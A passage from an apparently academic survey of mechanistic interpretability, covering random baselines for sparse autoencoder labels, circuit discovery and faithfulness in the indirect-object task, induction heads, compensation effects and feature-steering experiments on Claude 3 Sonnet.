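To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, the researchers showed people 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with real activating texts and texts written for other latents, without telling them which were which. The judges rated 79 per cent of the failed texts and 83 per cent of the real ones indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, and called only one failed text unrelated. Rewording the labels of these latents may therefore not help. If people cannot see any difference between the texts that activate a latent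 and those that do not, no description of the texts' meaning will separate them, though the network may be responding to something people overlook.

These rates probably do not hold for all latents. The researchers sampled 10,000 but kept only the 2,061 that were active often enough and still responded when their example texts were shortened. This filter may favour simpler features. They also found that larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity across seven types of autoencoder. Tian and colleagues count this as another drawback of scale, alongside splitting and absorption.

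### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they replaced all the weights except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. A third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so two occurrences of "river" had unrelated vectors.

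Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder. The researchers then gave it texts with certain tokens marked, and it used the label to predict whether those tokens activated the latent. In many settings, the scores for random and trained networks were similar, while the control's scores were close to chance. The gap between random and trained networks was wider for the smallest models. This agrees with an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues, in which label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

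A random network can produce such latents because text is already sparse. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a fixed set of weights treats a word in the same way each time. If an input is a sum of a few features,

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

then multiplying it by any matrix of weights W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

which has the same strengths in new directions. An autoencoder can then find those directions. In small experiments, random networks with non-linear steps seemed to make their inputs sparser still, but Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes to their results.

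Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in what the latents responded to. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero, while one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random networks. So labels for the two kinds of network could score equally well while describing different sorts of category, and the researchers do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from a trained network than from a random one.

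### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at once. The dictionaries were set to the correct size and sparsity. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered only three, although its reconstructions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other designs 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common features.

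For real activations, they built three handicapped autoencoders. The first had random decoder directions that never changed. In the second, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had random encoder weights that never changed, so training could adjust each latent's decoder direction and the threshold at which it switched on, but not the pattern it responded to. The results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma 2 were:

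| | Fully trained | Directions fixed | Directions nearly fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 in the second row. Labels for the dictionary with nearly fixed directions scored 0.88 on average, and labels for the trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not a judgment on autoencoders.

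The headline comparison uses the best handicapped dictionary for each measure, but no single handicapped dictionary kept up with the trained ones on every measure. Across three layers in two language models, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for identifying concepts and 20 of 30 for editing.

The nearly fixed directions could also move enough for this dictionary to learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting close enough to a given feature to line up with it fully, but it can line up partly. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in a space this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

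The comparison with a random encoder matters most for labels, because the encoder determines which texts activate a latent, and it was free to learn in the other two handicapped dictionaries. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents had labels that scored above 0.7, so training made a large difference. Still, 30 per cent is a lot for random patterns of activity. The test was also lenient, because the 50 inactive texts for each latent were random. One latent in a handicapped dictionary was labelled "terms related to measurements and quantities", and random texts rarely reveal that such a label is too broad.

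The editing test is weaker evidence about labels than it seems. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that its people speak French. To make the edit, the experimenter trains a mask that selects which latents to copy from the model's representation of another city. The score therefore measures what the selected latents can do together, and Korznikov and colleagues did not use it to check whether any single latent did what its label suggested.

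### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain as predictive of the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers ran many tests without correcting for their number. If an analyst tests 10,000 small regions and accepts any result that chance would produce 5 per cent of the time, about 500 will pass even when there is no real effect.

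A random version of BERT, an older language model, also has some activation patterns that correlate with whether a film review is positive. These correlations are weak, and a correction for multiple tests should remove them. Effects that are far too large to be chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to deal with. The correction does not remove them, because the effects are real and only their explanation is wrong.

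The paper therefore proposes a different comparison. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised versions of it, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 100 random versions, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper's examples use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, it could do so only at the middle layers. In a third test, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations. The trained embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Passing them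 through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between the trained and random models was statistically clear.

A layer that fails this test may still carry the information, because the test shows only what the trained layers have added. Embeddings already distinguish many nouns from verbs, and much of that distinction survives a pass through random layers. A comparison with a partly trained model can instead show when in training a property appeared.

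Several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, a deeper problem that random baselines do not address. The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network. Researchers choose which questions the model has to answer, what form it can take and how to score its errors, and the best explanation has the lowest average error. If two explanations tie, the evidence does not identify either. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit produces every output correctly when the other is switched off, so "the network works through A" and "the network works through B" look equally good. But when the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, although it should stay at 0 if the network works only through B. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves the explanation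 that includes both units.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
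| Association: a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | Researchers can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new attempts to get round it |
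| Counterfactual: on one prompt that the model wrongly answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

The second and third rungs differ because the same average effect can come from different changes in individual cases. If an intervention raises refusals from 50 to 60 in 100 prompts, it may have turned 10 answers into refusals and changed nothing else, or it may have turned 30 answers into refusals and 20 refusals into answers.

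Joshi and colleagues place label scores on the lowest rung of the causal ladder, association. If a label predicts when a latent will be active on new text, that shows an association between the text and the latent, whereas "this is the model's concept of refusal" is a claim about what the latent does. Comparisons with random baselines also concern only association. They can show that an association does not depend on training, but not what a latent's activity causes.

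Joshi and colleagues also regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic about claims concerning activations. An experimenter can run a network twice on the same prompt and change one activation the second time, whereas nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Counterfactuals stated in terms of a feature's label are still difficult to verify. For example, "Would the model have refused if it had taken this request to be harmful?" has a definite answer only if researchers know which activation would amount to taking it to be harmful.

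Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, divide the inference from observation to mechanism into smaller steps drawn from the history of neuroscience. They argue that researchers should treat the choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis, and allow for the influence of their measuring methods throughout. Researchers should then ask whether the network uses the information they have found. In people, many parts of the visual system carry information about an object's category, but only some of that information predicts how people categorise the object.

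Showing that a component is causally relevant to a behavior does not establish its causal role. When experimenters briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect does not reveal what the region itself contributes. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component performs, where the effects of changing it should appear and what should stay the same. A generic label would meet this standard poorly because it gives little indication of what should stay the same.

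Hu and colleagues would then ask how the components depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one half of the brain recovered after experimenters briefly silenced it, but not when they silenced both halves, which suggests that each half can restore the other. Finally, Hu and colleagues would look for what stays constant across conditions or training runs. If a subspace stays constant but its individual latents do not, researchers should go back and change the unit they started with.

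### The optimistic view

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) hold that neural networks contain explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They want these explanations to be causal-mechanistic, meaning that they trace the network's steps from input to output, and falsifiable, meaning that they make predictions that could prove wrong. The view has some initial plausibility because a network that handles inputs unlike any in its training data cannot be looking up stored answers, so something about its workings must account for its success.

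The results from random networks do not refute this, because most labels do not meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard. The label "active on measurements", for example, does not describe any steps from input to output. It is falsifiable in principle, but a test with random texts is unlikely to falsify it even if it is wrong. An optimist can therefore accept every baseline result and conclude that researchers have been scoring the wrong kind of description.

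When several explanations fit the data, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would choose between them by simplicity and other virtues that scientists look for in a theory. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this in part but argues that these virtues are not always enough to choose one. In the network with two copies of its input, the explanations through A and through B are equally simple, and swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so no general preference could favour either. The optimist has a good reply here, because a few more interventions showed that the right explanation includes both units. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish between the explanations. The disagreement is then more about whether researchers have the evidence to identify the right explanation than about whether networks contain one.

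### Random baselines and kinds

A category can beat a random baseline without being a kind. Suppose a latent's label scores 0.9, and no latent from 100 random versions of the network scores above 0.7. Training clearly contributed to that score. But the latent might still fail to activate on words like "short", vanish when researchers retrain the dictionary, or have no effect later in the network. The baseline rules out only the explanation that the score came from the text or the method. A statistically clear difference can also be small, as it was for the locations of places in Pythia.

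A category of features can fail to beat a baseline and still be a kind. One reason is that the published comparisons mostly concern averages. If half the latents in a trained network respond to single words and have labels that score 0.9, and the other half respond to abstract properties and have labels that score 0.7, the average is 0.8. A random network whose latents all respond to single words and have labels that score 0.8 would have the same average, even though it has no abstract latents. Heap and colleagues' entropy results suggest that real averages may hide such differences.

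A category can also come from the text and still matter to the network. Layers with random weights preserve much of the difference between nouns and verbs, but only a trained network has learned to do anything useful with it. A probe or label score may be the same in both networks even though the distinction plays a different role in each. Researchers have to change the activation in both networks and compare the effects to find that difference.

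A label can fail even if the latent picks out a real category. "Measurements" is a generic label for the latent that responds to weights, because it would fit latents that respond to lengths or volumes just as well. "Weights in kilograms" might fit that latent and no other. An analyst who finds that a label is generic should therefore try a narrower one before giving up on the latent, and test the new label on texts about lengths and volumes as well as on random texts.

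## Circuits and attention-head types as functional kinds

Attention-head types are named for what the heads do, whereas latents are usually labeled by the texts that activate them. Calling a head a "name mover" is a claim about its effect on the output, so researchers have tested such categories by intervention from the start.

### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers choose a narrow task and write prompts for it. They also write contrast prompts, which have the same form but lack the information needed for the answer or point to a different answer. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons, and whose edges carry one node's output to another.

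Activation patching is an interchange intervention that replaces the value of one node in this graph with the value it takes on a contrast prompt. A large drop in performance suggests that the node carries information the task requires. But the node may affect the answer only through later nodes, so path patching replaces just what one node sends to another along chosen routes.

The experimenter keeps the nodes or edges with large effects and ablates everything else. The share of the full model's performance that survives is the circuit's faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, calculate it as

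faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the correct answer outscores the contrast answer, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component set to its contrast value. If m is 3 for the circuit, 4 for the full model and 0 for the empty circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does.

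Testing a large model by hand takes too long. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published an algorithm that works backwards from the output, ablating each edge in turn and discarding those that make little difference. Faster methods estimate every edge's effect from gradients, average the estimates over all the prompts, and add edges from the highest-ranked down until faithfulness reaches a target, usually at least 80 per cent.

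### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit, which was found in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete prompts such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John gave a drink to". It scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of cases. The contrast prompts used three unrelated names, so they had no right answer.

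Wang and colleagues started at the output and traced the information back. They found 26 heads, out of the model's 144, and sorted them into seven types:

| Head type | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Pass on the same information, but attend to the token after the first "John" |
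| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

The evidence for some types is specific. When Wang and colleagues calculated what a name mover would write if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also separated two kinds of information that the duplicate-token and induction heads might pass on, the repeated name and its position. Changing only the position did at least 88 per cent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name did less than 8 per cent as much. These results specify both what should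 alter the answer and what should not, as Hu and colleagues recommend.

The circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name when everything outside it was ablated. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers was about as faithful, so faithfulness did not show which was the better account. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. If a circuit includes everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and the model should have the same effect on both. This held for random sets of heads and for whole head types, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which the two results differed by up to 87 per cent of the model's original preference. Most of these sets mixed several head types, and nobody could say what their members had in common.

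### Changed prompts and changed measures

Wang and colleagues summarised the circuit as a procedure that finds the names, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one left. The procedure should fail if the prompt also mentions that Mary was happy before John gives the drink, because both names then occur twice. But in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 Small still preferred "Mary" about 89 per cent of the time on such prompts.

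The isolated circuit did even better than the model, with a faithfulness of 1.29, and 2.59 when "Mary" occurred three times. This happened because the researchers' ablation cut the duplicate-token heads off from every name except the second "John". The heads could therefore flag only "John" as repeated, which happened to lead to the right answer. In the full model, these heads also received information from the second "Mary". A circuit can thus perform a task well in isolation through a mechanism that the full model does not use.

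Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits for these prompts and found the same heads, with some additional edges. The head types carried over to these prompts better than the procedure did. An analyst who knew only the procedure would have predicted failure, but with knowledge of what each head did, they could at least have known where to look for the explanation.

The faithfulness score also depends on how researchers carry out the ablation. Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads with average values, except at the positions where the circuit uses them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, ablated edges instead of heads, and the median score rose to well over 100 per cent. The scores fell when they used values from single contrast prompts or ignored positions. The score also depends on how researchers average across prompts.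 Suppose the model gives the right name a logit 4 higher than the wrong name on one prompt and 1 higher on another, while the circuit gives it a logit 2 higher on both. The average of the two circuit-to-model ratios is 125 per cent, but the ratio of the averages is 80 per cent.

Some of these choices have no correct option because they change the task. Replacing activations with their averages preserves what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting activations to zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the parts that make the model produce a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only when researchers also specify the ablation and the measure.

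The averages hide failures on individual prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) reports that the circuit's worst outputs were very different from the model's, even on the original task, and that romantic contexts were among the difficult cases. The number of edges needed also depends on the faithfulness target. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, in one model, 4,000 edges were enough for 90 per cent faithfulness on this task, but 95 per cent took 16,000.

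### One task, several mechanisms

A circuit can also score highly when the model performs the task in more than one way. Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object was in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for each task did badly on the other, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. But the circuit for the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. It consisted almost entirely of edges from those two circuits, yet an analyst who saw only the score might have taken it for one mechanism.

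They then looked for the same problem within single tasks by varying the wording, complexity or subject matter of the prompts. They counted a circuit as transferring if it explained the model's behaviour on another variant about as well as that variant's own circuit did. For the indirect-object task, they compared 21 pairs of circuits across three models. Both circuits transferred in only 3 pairs, one transferred in 14, and neither did in 4.

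Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* by tracing each prompt separately. They identified the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend where it does. In GPT-2 these signals depended heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. When they gave the model the task in four languages, it reused many of the same components but often sent different signals between them.

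"The indirect-object circuit" therefore looks more like jade, a single name for two different minerals, than like temperature, which supports generalizations across different materials. Researchers grouped the prompts by task, and findings about one group of prompts often fail to hold for another. Attention-head types are better candidates for kinds, but a description of a head that omits the signals it receives may still be too coarse to predict the effects of changing those signals.

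### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains the made-up words "kiv tol" and, later, "kiv" again. A previous-token head in an earlier layer marks "tol" as following "kiv". At the second "kiv", the induction head attends to the marked position and raises the score of "tol" as the next token.

The standard test for induction heads uses repeated sequences of random tokens, which the model cannot have memorised. A head passes if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the attended token's score. The test does not require a trained dictionary, so the category does not depend on random initialisation the way latents do, although researchers still have to choose a threshold for passing.

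Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found induction heads in transformers of many sizes. The heads formed during a short period of training when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe later experiments that held chosen activations fixed during training and separated the process into three sub-circuits. These findings come close to fitting Boyd's account of kinds, because a common cause seems to produce the same cluster of properties across models.

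Induction heads also support predictions beyond their definition. Wang and colleagues noticed that some heads in the indirect-object circuit attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the name. If these were induction heads, previous-token heads should be supplying them with information. The researchers used path patching to look for such heads and found two. Two of the suspected induction heads also passed the test on random tokens. The prediction was more informative than the generalisations about mousetraps that Shapiro calls "numbingly dull", because it led to the discovery of another part of the mechanism.

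The circuits for repeated sequences also transferred well. Rai and colleagues compared three variants of sequence completion in each of three models, and both circuits transferred in all nine pairs. But three variants is a small sample, and circuits that transfer within each model may still differ between models.

Olsson and colleagues showed by ablation that induction heads account for much of the ability of small attention-only models to learn from earlier text, but their evidence for larger models was mostly correlational. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. In 12 language models, learning a task from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of those heads had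 been induction heads earlier in training, so a head's type can change as the model learns.

There may also be more than one type of induction head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht et al., 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts, which matter for tasks such as translating a word. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. The broad category "induction head" is therefore too coarse for someone who wants to prevent verbatim copying, because it also includes the concept-level heads, and ablating those would be the wrong intervention.

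Even a narrowly defined induction head can play different roles. On random tokens, its output raises the score of the next token in the sequence. In the indirect-object circuit, later heads use its output to locate the first "John" and avoid it. Weiskopf's example of lateral inhibition is similar in that different eyes share an operation but not everything that depends on it. Knowing that a head is an induction head helps predict where it attends and what it needs from earlier layers, but predicting how ablating it will change the answer also requires knowing which later components use its output.

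### Other units

Attention heads are convenient units because the model's designers have already separated them, but one head can do several jobs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller et al.) uses "mediator" for any unit that carries a causal effect from input to output, and argues that the best choice depends on the aim of the study. Heads and neurons form a finite list, so researchers can test them one at a time. Directions in activation space may match concepts more closely, but there are infinitely many of them, and which ones researchers find depends partly on how they search.

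In 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are the latents of sparse autoencoders. These circuits can separate different uses of the same head or neuron. But if a "starts with S" latent fails to activate on "short", a circuit built from it will miss that word too. Retraining the autoencoder might also produce different nodes.

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2025, describe how a model produces one output on one prompt. The researchers train transcoders to replace the model's MLP layers, then trace how the transcoders' active latents contribute to each other and to the output. Because each graph covers a single prompt, it can't merge mechanisms from different prompts, as a circuit averaged over many prompts can. But the graph partly describes the transcoders rather than the original model, which may compute the same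 result differently. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another.

Franco and colleagues' method addresses that question, and it uses the model's own components without replacing them. Its edges are signals, which researchers can label as they label latents. On the indirect-object task, the labels fitted texts with strong signals significantly better than random texts for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. The comparison with random texts is lenient, as it is for latents, so these figures probably overstate how many labels are precise.

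Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) looked for parts that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. Such a part is a candidate mechanism because the weights determine what the network does with an activation. But the analyst still chooses to prefer few and simple parts, as with an autoencoder's sparsity penalty.

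The units would also have to meet different conditions to count as kinds. The same latent or piece of the weights can help process many prompts, so researchers can test whether it has the same effect on each. An attribution graph describes how the model processed one prompt, so it is evidence for a kind only if the same pattern of connections recurs on other prompts. To compare the graphs, researchers have to decide which differences to ignore.

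### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even after researchers choose a unit, more than one explanation may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, as interchange-intervention tests do, several algorithms fitted, and one algorithm could fit in several places.

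Not all such explanations conflict. Take an invented network with inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, which should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

The network answers "yes" when y is positive. One analyst interprets h₁ as "at least one input is 1", and another interprets it as the number of inputs that are 1. Both interpret h₂ as "both inputs are 1". If an experimenter swaps values of h₁ and h₂ between inputs, both interpretations predict every "yes" or "no" correctly. The first is coarser because it treats 1 and 2 as the same value. The difference appears only if a later part of the network uses the size of y. Swapping h₁ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0) raises y from 1 to 2, and only the second interpretation predicts that increase.

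Two circuits with different parts are a harder problem, because they attribute the same behavior to different heads rather than describing the same heads at different levels of detail. Wang and colleagues' completeness test is meant for such cases, but the number of sets of heads to test grows exponentially with the number of heads, so nobody can test them all in a large network.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might not need a unique explanation and could accept one that is good enough for prediction or control. This is reasonable when the candidate explanations agree on every intervention that matters to the user, but it doesn't help a user decide which attention head to ablate when each explanation implies a different choice.

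### Compensation

Ablating a correctly identified head may still not produce the expected effect. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads began to copy the name. They guessed that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favours networks with redundant parts.

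McGrath and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that later layers compensated for ablated ones in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla trained without dropout. They compared a layer's direct contribution to the model's recall of a fact with how much the answer changed when they ablated the layer. Some layers contributed a great deal, yet ablating them changed little, because later layers typically restored about 70 per cent of the loss. For example, if a layer added 10 points to the score of the right answer, removing it might lower the score by only 3.

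An ablation in such a network measures the layer's contribution minus the response of the other layers. The effect can therefore be small even when the layer normally contributes a lot, and a large effect may show only that no other layer could replace it. Interventions can also activate pathways that the intact model doesn't normally use. Backup name movers, for example, move the right name to the output only after the main name movers are ablated, so a description of the damaged model is partly wrong about the intact one.

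Compensation looks like multiple realisability within a single network, since different parts can produce the same behaviour. If so, a function such as "copies the name to the output" may be a better kind than any particular set of heads, as Chirimuuta's emphasis on patterns that survive damage suggests. Some safety researchers conclude, more pessimistically, that if a network can produce a harmful behaviour in many ways, finding and blocking one mechanism gives limited assurance.

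But the backup heads do not all work alike. Before the knockout, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one attended more to the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Together they nearly restored the original output on this task, but Bechtel and Mundale's point about grain applies. Heads that behave so differently might produce different mistakes on other sentences, in which case the damaged model would realise only a coarser version of the original function.

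### Circuits as parts of mechanisms

The new mechanists in philosophy explain a phenomenon by identifying parts whose organised activities produce it. Kästner and Crook apply this approach to neural networks in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers decompose a behaviour into simpler functions, locate the parts that perform them, and sometimes rebuild the mechanism to check their account.

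The main example from Chris Olah and colleagues is a circuit of about 50,000 parameters across five layers that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. They first sorted the neurons into families, then traced the connections by which detectors for simple lines feed detectors for curves. They used artificial images to rule out that the neurons detected only certain curved objects. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the circuit, and it responded to images much as the original did.

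In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza considers the objection that a neural network is not a genuine mechanism because it is an abstract computation without definite physical parts. He replies that researchers can treat an account of its functions as a "mechanism sketch" that omits the hardware. This is acceptable for most purposes, since the hardware rarely affects the answer. The account of the indirect-object circuit has a more serious omission. Wang and colleagues did not analyse the blocks of neurons, yet the model could not do the task when they knocked out every block after the first.

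Having several adequate explanations weakens the argument from rebuilding. A hand-built network that gives the right responses shows that the proposed mechanism could produce them, but another mechanism might too. The circuit that Nainani and colleagues isolated performed well for a reason that did not apply to the full model. The curve circuit is a stronger case because the researchers matched the responses and also read the circuit's structure from the original weights.

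Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true decomposition. They recommend studying unusual inputs and patterns of breakdown, because mechanisms that give the same answers on ordinary inputs can fail in different ways. The sentences with two Marys are a good example. This approach can rule out some of the rival explanations that faithfulness scores do not, but more than one may remain.

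Compensation is less of a problem for the mechanists, since organisms also adjust to damage and biologists still find mechanisms in them. A mechanism can include backup parts and the conditions under which they become active. Wang and colleagues took this approach when they added the backup heads to their circuit. This makes the account longer and harder to complete, because each combination of ablations may reveal more backups.

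Kästner and Crook also hope that findings about one model will transfer to others, and they cite the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Induction heads support this hope, but the evidence on the indirect-object task is mixed. In GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of them did not attend to the two names. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer network that solved a symbolic version of the task perfectly with two heads, one adding up information about the names and the other suppressing the wrong answers. If the principle is right, this variety is unsurprising, because the task is easy.

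Models may still be alike at a level above the heads. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extracted a small subspace for the task from each of six models, including three sizes of GPT-2. Removing this subspace reduced the models' ability to tell the right name from the wrong one almost to chance, while removing a random subspace had no effect. If these subspaces do the same thing in every model, the kind would be a pattern of activity that different sets of heads can produce, and a list of the heads in any one model would describe only one way of producing it.

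## Whether intervening on a feature does what its label predicts

Most labels for latents are based on the texts that activate them, but anyone who uses a latent to control a model also treats its label as a prediction. If the label is "coffee", raising the latent's activity should make the model write about coffee, and lowering it should make the model stop. Such predictions often hold in published examples, and researchers have more recently begun to test when they fail.

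### Three ways to change a latent

Suppose a is the activation, d is the latent's direction, scaled to length 1, and f is the latent's current activity. An experimenter can replace a with:

- a + c·d, which adds the direction in a chosen amount c;
- a + (t − f)·d, which fixes the latent at a chosen value t (researchers often call this clamping);
- a − f·d, which ablates the latent by fixing it at zero.

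If a latent's activity is 2, adding 5 raises it to about 7, fixing it at 5 raises it by 3, and ablating the latent lowers it by 2, to 0. If the latent is off, adding 5 and fixing it at 5 are the same operation, and ablation does nothing. So ablation can show what a latent contributes only where it is naturally active, while the other two operations can switch it on in contexts where it would never be active otherwise.

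A successful intervention must produce the change that the label predicts and leave most other things unchanged. A stronger intervention should also have a larger effect, at least until the model breaks down, and the result should hold in contexts other than the one where the experimenter first saw it. A short label doesn't specify much of this. For example, the label "coffee" doesn't settle whether an answer about tea is a near miss or a failure, so an experimenter who decides only after reading the output can count an answer about almost any hot drink as a success.

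### Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024

The best-known demonstrations are in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest recorded activity, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. When they set a latent for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge in an answer that otherwise wouldn't have contained one. The researchers had written both labels from texts that activated the latents, then intervened where the latents were inactive, so the method didn't guarantee that the effects would match the labels. But the labels predicted only the theme of the output, and nobody could have worked out from "Golden Gate Bridge" that the model would claim to be the bridge rather than, say, recommend a visit.

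The experiments on computer code are more informative. One latent was active on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. Fixing it at a high value on correct code caused the model to make up an error message. Fixing it at a large negative value on code with a bug caused the model to predict the output the code would have produced without the bug. In one case the model rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on details of the prompt.

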